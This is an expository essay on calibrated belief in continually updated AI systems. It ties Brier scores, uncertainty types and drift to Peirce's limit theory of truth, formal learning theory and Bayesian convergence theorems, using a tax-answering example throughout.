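# Calibrated belief in AI systems that are updated continually

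## What calibrated belief is, and what it means to keep updating

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. If rain falls on about 60 of the 100 days for which a weather service gave a 60% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that level. AI developers apply the same standard to systems that attach a probability to each answer. The usual check is to wait for the outcomes and count them. This works less well for a system that its developers keep changing after release than for a finished system with a complete record. The difficulty is partly an engineering problem and partly an old philosophical question about whether knowledge needs an end point to aim at.

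Suppose that a firm deploys a system to answer customers' questions about income tax, and that accountants check a sample of the answers a few weeks later. For the first months, the system gets 10% of questions about home-office deductions wrong and assigns each answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, which matches its accuracy. Then the error rate on these questions rises to 30%, though the answers read as fluently as before. A probability of 0.9 is now too high. 0.7 would be right if the error rate has stopped changing and the errors are spread evenly across these questions. Nobody knows yet whether either condition holds, but the system still has to assign a probability to its next answer. The change is also easy to miss. If home-office questions make up a tenth of the traffic and the error rate on the rest stays at 10%, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12%.

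### Credence and Bayes' rule

The 0.9 expresses a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. As Joyce (2009) sets out these laws for belief, a contradiction gets a lower credence than a logical truth, every other credence lies between those two, and the credences in "X or Y" and "X and Y" add up to the same total as the credences in X and in Y. Coherence is a weak demand, because a system that gives 0.9 to "this answer is right" and 0.1 to "this answer is wrong" is coherent whatever its error rate.

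Evidence enters through conditionalization: the new credence in a claim is the old credence in it given the evidence learned. Bayes' rule computes that number. It multiplies the prior (the credence before the evidence) by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and divides by the probability of the evidence overall. Say the prior is 0.2 that the error rate on home-office questions has moved to 30%, and 0.8 that it is still 10%. An accountant then finds that an answer is wrong. The posterior, the credence after the evidence, that the rate has moved is

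(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43.

If the accountant instead checks ten answers and finds three wrong, the posterior is about 0.54, and the credence that the next answer is right is 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.7, or about 0.79. But the calculation includes only two possible error rates and assumes that the same one applied to all ten answers. If the rate changed halfway through, the rule would still produce a credence, and the accountant couldn't tell from the result that the assumption was wrong.

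### Calibration and the Brier score

To measure calibration on a finite record, an analyst groups the forecasts by the probability stated and compares each group with its outcomes. Take 200 forecasts. In 100 of them the forecaster said 0.8, and 70 of the events happened. In the other 100 the forecaster said 0.3, and 30 happened. The gap is 0.1 in one group and zero in the other, and each group holds half the forecasts, so the binned calibration error is 0.05. (Statisticians have stricter measures, some of them built for outcomes that follow no fixed law.)

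A low calibration error is easy to get. Half of the 200 events happened, so a forecaster who said 0.5 every time would have an error of zero without telling anyone which events to expect. The forecaster who said 0.8 too often could also remove that error by adding 50 events that are certain to happen and falsely reporting 0.8 for them. Then 120 of the 150 events given 0.8 would have happened, which is exactly 80%. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, concluded more generally that a calibration score over a short run gives forecasters an incentive to hedge.

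Proper scoring rules remove that inducement because they give forecasters the lowest expected penalty for reporting their real credence. BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration* illustrates the strict version with a 70% probability, relative to which every other probability has lower expected accuracy. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.22 for saying 0.8 and 0.25 for saying 0.9. In the record of 200 forecasts, the penalties total 22 for the forecasts of 0.8 and 21 for those of 0.3, so the Brier score is 43/200, or 0.215.

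That score splits into parts, and the split takes a few lines of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) goes through. Write p for the probability stated in a group and q for the frequency observed there. The average penalty in the group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Average this over the groups, weighting each by its share of the forecasts, and write ȳ for the overall frequency. The result is

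Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Forecasters call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability (lower is better, despite the name) is the squared miscalibration, here 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency. Since 0.7 and 0.3 each lie 0.2 from 0.5, it is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.25. The score is therefore 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.215. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reaches the same figures more intuitively, by comparing the issued forecasts with two alternatives. Replacing every 0.8 with the 0.7 that the record supports lowers the score to 0.21, an improvement of 0.005. Forecasting the base rate of 0.5 every time gives perfect reliability but no resolution, and the score is 0.25, which is 0.04 worse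 than the corrected forecasts.

Recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match the past record, lowers only the reliability term of this split. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that reducing the remaining loss requires a score that keeps more of the information in the inputs, or better inputs. In the tax case, the Brier score on home-office questions is 0.09 when the system states a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. If it becomes right only 70% of the time, the score rises to 0.25. Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the score to 0.21, which removes a quarter of the increase. The stated probabilities then match the system's accuracy, but it is still right only 70% of the time.

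The figures depend on how the forecasts are grouped. If every forecast has a different probability, each group holds a single event. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that resolution and uncertainty then cancel, so the reliability term equals the whole score. Modern classifiers output probabilities to many decimal places, so an analyst has to choose bins before the split is informative.

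### How a system can carry its uncertainty

The simplest form of belief in an AI system is an output probability. A classifier divides a total of 1 among the candidate answers, and anyone who knows the outcomes can check these probabilities by counting how often the answers were right. But a probability doesn't show what it is based on. A 0.7 may rest on thousands of similar questions where the answer was right 70% of the time, or on two rival accounts of the tax rules, one giving 0.9 and the other 0.5.

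A distribution over parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, represents the rival accounts separately. The system holds many settings of the parameters, each with a weight, whereas an ordinary model has only one setting. With equal weight on the two rivals, the averaged prediction is still 0.7, and its entropy (a measure of spread, highest for a fair coin at one bit) is 0.88 bits. The average of the rivals' individual entropies is 0.73 bits. The difference of 0.15 bits is the standard measure of how much of the doubt comes from not knowing which account is true. However, the distribution covers only the settings that its designers included, so if the true account of the rules lies outside the model family, the system can never give it any weight.

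Computing a full distribution takes too much computation for large networks, so developers often train an ensemble of several independent networks and use their disagreement in place of the distribution. This is less trustworthy. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proved that in one training regime the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real ignorance stays fixed. In another, the disagreement equals leftover noise from the networks' random starting values, and a training setting controls the size of that noise. The networks may therefore agree only because they were trained the same way.

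A prediction set is a list of answers meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does. A long list indicates doubt, but the list doesn't rank its answers. Coverage can also be 90% over all questions but only 70% on questions about home offices.

The last form is words, such as "probably" or "this depends on whether you rent". Words can express the reason for a doubt, which a single number can't, and customers need no training to read them. But words have no fixed numerical meaning, so someone has to convert them to numbers before measuring calibration. A language model's stated confidence also may not match the probabilities it computes for its own output.

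Whatever form it takes, the uncertainty is the model's own and isn't evidence that the model is right. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, insist on this distinction and on external checks, which accountants provide in the tax case.

### Uncertainty that more data removes

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how outcomes depend on inputs, and it should shrink as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew that dependence exactly. *JUCAL* (2026) defines the two in roughly this way and adds that measuring further features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, two customers may type the same question but need different answers because one of them rents. If the system sees only the question, collecting more questions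 won't reduce this uncertainty, but asking customers whether they rent would.

The border between reducible and irreducible error also depends on the choice of model. A model too simple for the tax code will keep making certain errors no matter how much data it gets. Some researchers count those errors as irreducible, while others count them as reducible because a better model would remove them. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) documents this disagreement.

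Young's objection goes deeper. It uses an example with two kinds of case, A and B. All the training data are of kind A, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. For kind B, a single hidden bit fixes every outcome. The system learns nothing about B from a million A cases, but it would learn the hidden bit from one B case. The uncertainty about B is therefore not due to chance, yet more of the same data would not reduce it. Young concludes that "reducible" is meaningless unless we specify where the new data come from. The same problem arises when B cases are merely rare. If one case in 10,000 is of kind B, the system learns almost nothing about B from a sample much smaller than 10,000. This matters in practice because a deployed system mostly collects whatever its users happen to send.

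Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a compatible view from decision theory. They define reducible uncertainty as the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after infinitely many further observations, given a particular loss, learning method and policy for gathering data. They consider this definition sound, but because nobody ever has infinite data, they advise estimating how much the next finite batch will reduce uncertainty. Drift strengthens the case for that advice. Thousands of checked answers had established that the error rate on home-office questions was 10%. Once the rate changes, those answers no longer measure the current rate, and the uncertainty they had removed returns.

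### Two kinds of drift

An error rate can climb from 10% to 30% because the inputs have changed or because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The literature calls a change in the inputs covariate shift or virtual drift, and a change in the relation concept drift or real drift (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*).

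Suppose that some home-office questions are simple, with an error rate of 5%, and others are hard, with an error rate of 55%. If one question in ten is hard, the overall error rate is 10%. If half are hard, perhaps because the firm has taken on many self-employed customers, it is 30%, even though no tax rule has changed and the system is as accurate as before on each kind of question. Now suppose instead that the legislature rewrites the deduction and the same customers ask the same questions, but the system's answers to 20 in every 100 questions, which used to be right, are now wrong.

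When both causes act together, the rise can be split between them. The formula in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first changes the inputs while keeping the old relation, and then changes the relation. If the share of hard questions rises to 30%, the old error rates predict an overall error rate of 20%. The change in inputs therefore accounts for ten of the twenty points, and a changed relation must account for the other ten.

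When the mix of questions changes, whether a system stays calibrated depends on how finely it had divided its credences. A system that gave 0.95 on simple questions and 0.45 on hard ones stays calibrated, and its average stated probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 without any repair. A system that gave 0.9 to every question was equally calibrated before the change but is badly overconfident after it. Resolution, which looked like a separate virtue, therefore protects calibration when the mix changes. It doesn't protect calibration when a deduction is rewritten.

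Inputs can also shift towards a region that was sparse in the earlier data or expand into a new one, such as customers who file in another country, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates these two cases. A new region has no earlier relation to compare with, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures changes in the relation only on inputs common to both periods. It also lists unrecorded factors as one cause of a changed relation. If more customers rent and the system has no record of who rents, a change in the customers looks like a change in the rules.

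The labels are hard to apply in practice. In its card fraud example, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classes holiday spending as real drift and new tactics by fraudsters as virtual drift. The reverse seems at least as natural, and each probably changes both the inputs and the relation. The distinction still matters for choosing a response. According to *What Changed?* (2026), a changed relation needs retraining, while changed inputs need reweighting or new data, and retraining on them wastes checked answers and can make calibration worse. The error rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Changed inputs can be detected without checked answers, but a changed relation usually cannot, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes. That paper also distinguishes abrupt drift, like a law that takes effect on 1 January, from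 incremental drift, like a tax office that grows stricter each year.

### Training once, retraining, and updating without end

In one-off training, developers fit the model, release it and do not change its parameters afterwards. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that large language models are mostly trained in big steps before release, and that praising one in a chat does not change its weights. Periodic retraining produces a new version from newer data, either on a schedule or after a trigger such as falling performance or a drift alarm. Continual updating changes the deployed system repeatedly in response to new evidence, with no planned final update. Afdideh and colleagues describe a continuum from retraining on all the data, through training on a recent window, to learning from each case as it arrives.

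The research field called continual learning is narrower than its name suggests. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that its classical methods assumed a training stage before deployment, in which tasks arrive one after another and the main danger is forgetting old abilities while learning new ones. They also give the Bayesian interpretation, in which the posterior from one task becomes the prior for the next. Continual updating is then conditionalization repeated indefinitely, though real training methods only approximate it.

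Sometimes developers have little choice but to keep updating a model. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance models at Bosch over five years and 25 product configurations, where machines generate too much sensor data to store it all and retrain on it repeatedly. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included simple fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. In the United States, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) also allows for repeated updates by letting makers of medical devices describe planned changes to an AI model in advance, instead of filing a new submission for each one. The plans can cover anything from occasional updates of a mostly locked device to continuous ones, according to the law firm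 Ropes & Gray (2024).

Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor, has the fastest published update cycle of these examples, at about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how, in each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it.

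At that pace, it is hard to estimate a version's error rate by counting its mistakes. Suppose the tax system changed every five hours and accountants checked 50 home-office answers a day. They would check about ten answers from each version. A version with a true error rate of 10% makes three or more errors in ten answers about 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% does so about 62% of the time, so three errors are only a hint that the rate is high. Pooling the versions gives a longer record, but it combines the results of many different systems.

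A longer record can also mislead. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines calibration by a long-run proportion, so that 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. If the tax system had given each answer a 0.8 probability of being right from the start, through 1,000 answers at a 10% error rate and 1,000 more at 30%, it would be perfectly calibrated over its lifetime, since 1,600 of the 2,000 answers would be right. Yet its stated probability would have been too low by 0.1 in the first half and too high by 0.1 in the second. A count over the last 1,000 answers alone would show the overconfidence, but the next change in the rules would make that count obsolete too. With no last day on which to count, it is unclear which stretch of the record the word "calibrated" describes.

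## From 1877: truth and justification as limits of inquiry

The idea of judging beliefs against an end point of inquiry comes mainly from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician and scientist. In essays of 1877 and 1878, he described inquiry as the struggle to get from doubt to settled belief, and compared four ways of settling it, which Legg (2014) sets out in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*. People can refuse to consider contrary evidence, accept what an institution dictates, adopt the most elegant set of beliefs, or use the method of science. The method of science assumes that real things exist independently of our opinions, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about them will reach the same conclusion.

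Peirce made two claims about limits that readers often conflate. The first, about truth, is that the true opinion is the one inquiry would settle on if it went far enough. The second, about justification, is that we are right to rely on induction because it corrects its own errors if we persist in it. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, explains why the two claims need to be kept separate. If "true" simply meant "whatever the scientific method converges to", then saying that the method converges to the truth would be trivial and would not defend induction.

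### Truth as a limit

Peirce approached truth through a general rule about meaning, which he introduced in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). The rule is that we clarify a concept by asking what practical effects we expect when it applies. If we call a diamond hard, we expect that few other substances will scratch it. Similarly, calling a statement true means expecting that further inquiry will not overturn it. Peirce's example is the speed of light, which one investigator measures using the transits of Venus, another using the eclipses of Jupiter's satellites, and others using different methods. Their first results differ, but move towards a common value as each investigator perfects their method.

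Peirce compared inquiry with calculating pi. The figure 3.14159 is slightly wrong, and so is every longer decimal, but the error shrinks as the calculation goes on. In a 1901 dictionary entry, quoted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Pragmatic Truth • 5* (2024), he defined truth as a statement's agreement with the "ideal limit" of endless investigation, and added that a true statement must include an admission of its own inaccuracy. However, someone calculating pi knows how large the remaining error can be, which inquirers rarely do. In the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …, for example, the error after 1,000 terms is smaller than the next term, which is about 0.002.

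Legg stresses that by the "end" of inquiry Peirce meant its aim, not a day on which inquiry finishes. This end is an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics. In a manuscript, Peirce called the ultimate opinion an ideal, because we may always gain more experience and reason further.

Peirce also became more cautious about whether inquiry would converge on the truth. In 1878 he called convergence a "great law", but in 1893 he changed this to a "great hope" (Liszka, 2019, *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*). In 1900 he explained this hope using the example of a fire that seems to be about three miles away. If people measured the distance a hundred times, the results would cluster around one number, and after a million measurements they would cluster more markedly. Peirce admitted that after a billion the clustering might begin to weaken. People who measure something hope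 that there is one value to which the results keep drawing closer.

The philosophers Christopher Hookway and Cheryl Misak conclude that Peirce came to treat convergence as only a hope that guides inquiry. Liszka disagrees. He thinks the hope rests on a mathematical proof that convergence is possible and on the many questions science has already settled. He may be right about Peirce, but the proof covers only cases where there is a fixed value to find.

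### Objections to the limit account

For Peirce, the final opinion is the one that sufficient inquiry would produce, whether or not anyone carries out that inquiry. Bertrand Russell took it to be the last opinion that anybody holds. He remarked that the last man on earth would be busy keeping warm and finding food, and that his opinions would hardly be wiser than ours. This misreads Peirce, who had allowed in 1878 that people might all accept an arbitrary proposition until the species died out.

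Defining truth by what inquiry would produce is difficult when facts seem lost for good. J. J. C. Smart gives the example that Churchill sneezed twice more than Roosevelt on a certain date in 1941. Nobody counted, yet the statement is surely true or false. Peirce replied to such worries that we can't be sure what will stay undiscoverable. Auguste Comte had named the chemical composition of the stars as unknowable shortly before the spectroscope began to reveal it. But the stars were still shining when the spectroscope arrived, whereas the sneezes have left no trace. If a company replaces a version of a model after five hours, it can still measure that version's error rate years later, provided it keeps the weights and the users' questions. If it deletes them, the error rate is lost in the same way as the number of sneezes.

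Richard Rorty objected that an "ideal audience", before whom justification would guarantee truth, makes no more sense than a largest integer. Legg answers this charge of incoherence with the calculus, where an infinite sum of ever thinner rectangles gives a definite area, so an endless process can determine a value without having a last step. Rorty also pointed out that everyone could hold a belief for any length of time and still have to give it up later. He concluded that truth can't be a goal of inquiry, because nobody could recognise it when they reached it. Legg accepts, as Peirce did, that we can never be certain which of our beliefs are true, but replies that inquirers who expect a single answer are more likely to make progress. This is a reason to keep hoping for one, though it doesn't help anyone tell whether they have found it.

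W. V. O. Quine objected that a limit depends on the notion of "nearer than", which makes sense for numbers but not for theories. Robert Almeder replied that the probability that a proposition is correct approaches a limit, but Liszka points out that Peirce refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses. On Liszka's own reading, the estimates that induction produces approach the truth, while theories can be replaced. Legg tries to defend the notion for theories too, counting one theory as nearer the truth than another if it makes new predictions that come true. Copernicus's theory passes this test even though it also implied that Mercury and Venus should change size appreciably during the year, which seemed false at the time. The test is easier to apply with hindsight, since later astronomers removed the false predictions. Quine's objection has little force for an error rate, however, because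 28% is nearer to 30% than 10% is.

Another objection assumes that inquiry must at some point be complete. Mark Johnston argued that the limit would have to contain an ideal theory from which every truth follows, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out for any theory rich enough to express arithmetic. Legg answers that Peirce needs every question to be answered at some time, but doesn't need a time at which all of them have been answered. Suppose that two new questions arrive each day and that inquirers answer one a day, in order of arrival. Every question eventually gets an answer, but the backlog keeps growing, and by day 1,000 there are 1,000 questions waiting. In *Statistical Method and the Peircean Account of Truth* (2000), Reynolds credits an earlier version of this point to Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour, whose *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989)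 asks under what conditions inquiry can eventually answer each clear question.

### Induction as a method that corrects itself

Peirce's example of induction is a Greek who has seen the tide rise a few times. He guesses that it will rise every half-day for ever, tests the guess for a while and provisionally accepts it. Peirce thought the only possible justification for this was that the method, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin explains the "must" as a guarantee that covers every possibility compatible with what the inquirer doesn't doubt, so the Greek can check it himself without knowing which possibility is actual.

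For proportions, the guarantee comes from the law of large numbers, under which the proportion observed in random draws approaches the true proportion as the number of draws grows. If accountants check about 1,070 randomly chosen answers, their estimate has at least roughly a 95% chance of being within three percentage points of the system's error rate, whatever that rate is, provided it stays the same throughout. The word "must" is slightly too strong here because, as Reynolds notes, the theorem gives convergence with probability one, and it is still logically possible for a fair coin to land heads forever.

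The condition that the rate stays the same matters more. In a remark that Reynolds quotes, Peirce wrote that limited experience, as it grows, comes to match the long-run pattern, "if anything is true in the long run". Sometimes there is no long-run rate to match. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 answers, 30% for the next 10,000, 10% for the next 100,000, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the one before. The overall error rate is about 28% after the second block, 12% after the third and 28% after the fourth, and it keeps swinging between these values. In a grant application of 1902, Peirce declared that not even a malign power could make induction go wrong in the end. He could defend that claim here, but only because the estimate never settles on any value, true or false.

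Hans Reichenbach made the condition explicit in his defence of induction in the 1930s. His rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event as the frequency observed so far. By the definition of a limit, these estimates approach the long-run frequency if there is one, and no other rule could find one that doesn't exist.

Hilary Putnam used long-run success to compare methods. According to Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999), he argued that Rudolf Carnap's "confirmation functions", which measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis, were not the best means of converging to the truth. In 1965 Putnam and E. Mark Gold both published work on computations that may change their answer a finite number of times. For example, no general procedure can always decide in a finite time whether a given computer program will ever stop. But a procedure can run the program, output "never stops" while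 it runs, and switch to "stops" if it halts. For every program, the output is eventually right and stays right, after at most one change. This kind of success became known as identification in the limit. Putnam, Glymour and Kelly developed the approach into a normative framework for scientific reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*.

*Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) establishes which questions about the true average of random data a computer can answer in the limit, when that average is an exact fraction. A computer can answer such a question with finitely many mistakes exactly when it could answer it in the limit if it were told the true average. The proof uses a rule by Thomas Cover, which takes a list of all the candidate fractions and draws a shrinking interval around the observed average. The rule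 outputs the earliest fraction on the list that lies in the interval, provided that its place on the list is below a slowly rising cap. The interval shrinks slowly enough that, with probability one, it eventually always contains the true average and excludes every fraction earlier on the list, so the output stays correct from then on.

Identifying a rate this way can take a long time. If the list orders the fractions between 0 and 1 by their denominators, 3/10 comes 29th, and under the schedule Leshem describes, the cap doesn't reach 29 until after 700,000 observations. At 50 checked answers a day, accountants would need more than 38 years to identify an error rate of exactly 30%, and the rate would have to stay the same throughout.

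### Three standards and the raven problem

How much a method can guarantee depends on the problem. Lin shows this with an inquirer who looks at ravens one by one and asks whether all ravens are black. After each observation, a method outputs "yes", "no" or a question mark for suspended judgement. The background assumption is that if some ravens are not black, the inquirer would eventually see one.

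*Uniform convergence* requires a single number n such that, in every possible case, the method's answer is true from the nth observation onwards. No method can achieve this for the question of whether all ravens are black. Suppose n is 1,000. In one case all ravens are black, and in another the first 1,000 are black and the next is white. The first 1,000 observations are the same in both cases, so the method gives the same answer, which isn't true in at least one of them. The same argument works for any other number.

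*Pointwise convergence* requires that in every possible case the answer is true from some observation n onwards, but n can differ between cases. Ordinary induction, which answers "yes" until a non-black raven turns up and "no" from then on, meets this standard. If all ravens are black, its answer is true from the start, and if the first non-black raven is the 5,000th, its answer is true from the 5,000th observation onwards.

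An inquirer who uses such a method may never know that it has converged. After a million black ravens, the evidence is still what it would be if the next raven were white. No signal could reliably mark the point at which "yes" is final. If all ravens are black, the signal would have to light up at some point, say after the 2,000th raven. But it would also light up then if the 2,001st raven were white, and it would be wrong. Only "no" can be proved, by observing a white raven. Schulte describes this as a precise version of Peirce's fallibilism, since inquiry settles on the truth but may never yield certainty.

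*Stability* requires that, in every possible case, once a method outputs the true answer, it keeps doing so as observations accumulate. Ordinary induction is stable, but a method that outputs a question mark forever is also stable, because it never outputs a true answer in the first place. Stability is therefore useful only in combination with convergence.

### Carnap's complaint and Lin's answer

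In 1945 Carnap complained that long-run norms don't help with what we care about, which is what to believe in the short run. Pointwise convergence does permit absurd behaviour. A method could output "no" after ten black ravens, against all the evidence, return to "yes" after 500, and still converge.

Lin, developing an idea of Putnam's, answers that a method should meet the highest standard the problem allows. For ravens, that standard is pointwise convergence plus stability, which together forbid outputting "no" before a non-black raven has appeared. Suppose a method outputs "no" after ten black ravens. To converge to the truth if all ravens are black, it must later switch to "yes", say after 500 black ravens. If the 501st raven is then white, "no" was true all along, so the method is unstable because it gave up a true answer it already had. A requirement on the whole sequence of answers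 therefore limits what a method may output now.

This meets Carnap's complaint only in part, because a method that outputs a question mark for the first million black ravens and "yes" after that still satisfies both requirements. To rule out such pointless waiting, we would need a further standard of speed. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (Schulte 2001) lists fast convergence as a separate aim. Lin's norm also doesn't specify how confident to be in a "yes", a question that Bayesian convergence theorems address. Isaac Levi objected to Peirce on different grounds, arguing that inquirers should care about avoiding error at the next change of belief.

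Lin's general thesis is that a method is justified only if it achieves the highest achievable standard for the problem at hand, though he leaves the full ranking of standards open. For an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, even pointwise convergence is unachievable, because unlucky draws can always mislead. Lin therefore settles for statistical consistency, which Peirce had already used in 1878. It requires that, for any margin of error and any probability below one, there is a sample size beyond which the estimate lies within that margin with at least that probability.

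### When the answer moves

All these guarantees assume a question whose answer stays the same while the evidence comes in. "All ravens are black" covers past, present and future ravens, so one white raven permanently refutes it. But a white raven seen last year doesn't refute "All the ravens in this valley are black at present", because it may have died since. The firm with the tax system has this second kind of question, because it wants to know whether the error rate on home-office answers is above 20% today.

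Suppose the accountants learned each day's exact error rate that evening, which is better evidence than the firm could ever have. The legislature may still rewrite the deduction on any night. On the morning after a change, the accountants have the same evidence as if nothing had changed, so any method's answer for that day is wrong in one of the two cases. If the changes eventually stop, a method that repeats yesterday's answer is right from the second day after the last change, so it converges pointwise, although nobody can tell that a change was the last. If the changes may go on forever, every method has some possible history in which it never stops making errors, so no method is guaranteed to converge even pointwise.

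Stability becomes a fault when the error rate changes. If the rate rises from 10% to 30%, "below 20%" stops being true, and a method that keeps its old answer will be wrong every day from then on. To stay correct, it would have to change its answer on the day the rate changes, before any evidence of the change has arrived. Lin derived the ban on defying the evidence from convergence and stability together, so that derivation fails as well.

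Putting a date on the question makes the answer fixed again, because nothing that happens in April can change the error rate in the second week of March. At 50 answers a day, the accountants checked 350 that week, which leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way if the rate is near 30%. Checking April's answers doesn't narrow that margin. Checking the rest of the March answers would, if the firm kept them, but by then customers may be getting answers from a different version under different rules.

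Under Lin's thesis, the firm should still look for the best achievable standard, but that standard now depends on how fast the rate can move. Suppose the rate moves by at most one point a week, and the firm averages the checks from the last few weeks. With a rate near 30%, a three-week average has a standard error of about 1.4 points and can lag behind the current rate by one point. A ten-week average has a standard error of about 0.8 points but can lag by 4.5. Because of this trade-off, the estimate never becomes exact, however long the firm keeps checking. The limit of one point a week is also an assumption about the future. Past weeks can support it, but a new tax law could move the rate by more than that overnight.

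## From 1937: proofs that Bayesian opinion converges, and what they assume

The methods in the raven problem output "yes", "no" or a question mark. A Bayesian inquirer has a credence, so converging to the truth means that the credence approaches 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Critics have long complained that the prior is arbitrary, and Bayesians usually reply with convergence theorems, which give conditions under which enough evidence makes the prior irrelevant. The French mathematician Paul Lévy proved the basic theorem in 1937. Joseph Doob applied the idea to unknown quantities in 1949, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applied it to disagreements between forecasters in 1962.

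### Lévy's theorem and why it holds

Take a hypothesis H that the complete, infinite record of observations would settle, such as "the tax system will one day make its last error". Write P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) for the credence in H after n observations. Lévy's theorem, also called the zero-one law, states that with P-probability 1

P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1 if H is true, and P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) → 0 if H is false.

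The inquirer must update by conditionalization, and their credences must be countably additive. Countable additivity means that for any infinite list of events, no two of which can happen together, the credence that one of them happens is the sum of the credences in each. The observations don't have to be independent or follow a stable law.

P is the inquirer's own prior, so "with P-probability 1" only means that the inquirer is certain of converging. Clark Glymour and John Earman objected that the theorem therefore establishes only an expectation of convergence, which may be wrong. Huttegger accepts this point in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022).

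The proof starts from the martingale property, which is that the credence an inquirer expects to have after the next observation equals their credence now. In the earlier example, an accountant had a credence of 0.2 that the error rate had moved from 10% to 30%. A wrong answer would raise this to 0.429, and a right answer would lower it to 0.163. The accountant puts the probability of a wrong answer at 0.14, so the expected credence is 0.14 × 0.429 + 0.86 × 0.163, which is 0.2.

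A credence with this property can't keep swinging between two values forever. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if H is true and always trades at the inquirer's current credence. A trader buys it when the price falls below 0.4 and sells when the price rises above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time. The trader can lose at most 0.4, on a last ticket whose price never rises above 0.6. No trading strategy has an expected profit when prices have the martingale property, so the expected gains can't exceed 0.4 and the expected number of such rises is at most two. The probability of infinitely many rises is therefore zero. The same argument works for every other pair of prices, so with probability one the credence settles on some value.

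That value must also be the truth value of H, 1 or 0. By countable additivity, for any ε > 0 there is an event E that depends on only finitely many observations and agrees with H except with probability ε. Once those observations are in, the inquirer knows whether E happened, so the expected distance between the credence in H and its truth value is at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this distance goes to zero as observations accumulate.

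### Doob's theorem about a fixed quantity

Doob's theorem concerns an unknown quantity θ, such as an error rate. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, sets out the conditions. Chance draws θ once from the prior, and every observation is then an independent draw from the same distribution, P_θ. Different values of θ must also give different distributions, or no amount of data could distinguish them. Let θ₀ be the true value and B any neighbourhood of it, such as the range within one percentage point. Then

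P(θ is in B | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1

with probability 1 when the data come from P_θ₀, for every θ₀ in some set that has prior probability 1. The main idea of the proof is that an infinite record reveals the frequency of every outcome, by the law of large numbers, and the frequencies reveal θ. The full record would therefore settle whether θ is in B, and Lévy's argument applies.

Researchers still rely on the theorem. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates it for a "static latent model", in which the hidden quantity never changes, a condition that drift violates.

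A result that holds with "prior probability 1" can also have many exceptions. If an accountant is certain from the outset that the error rate is 10%, the theorem applies, but the accountant will be wrong forever if the rate is anything else. Miller replies that this is a fault of the prior. For a model with finitely many parameters, a prior density that is positive everywhere confines the exceptions to a set of zero length, area or volume. Miller concedes, though, that we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular value is one of them.

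### Forecasts that merge without settling

Blackwell and Dubins asked when two people who see the same evidence will come to make the same forecasts. Let P and Q be their priors over infinite records. After n shared observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the record. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1 if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If the condition holds in both directions, both people are certain that their forecasts will merge. The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the record so far. This ratio is a martingale under P, so it converges, and the two people can disagree about the future only to the extent that the ratio may still change.

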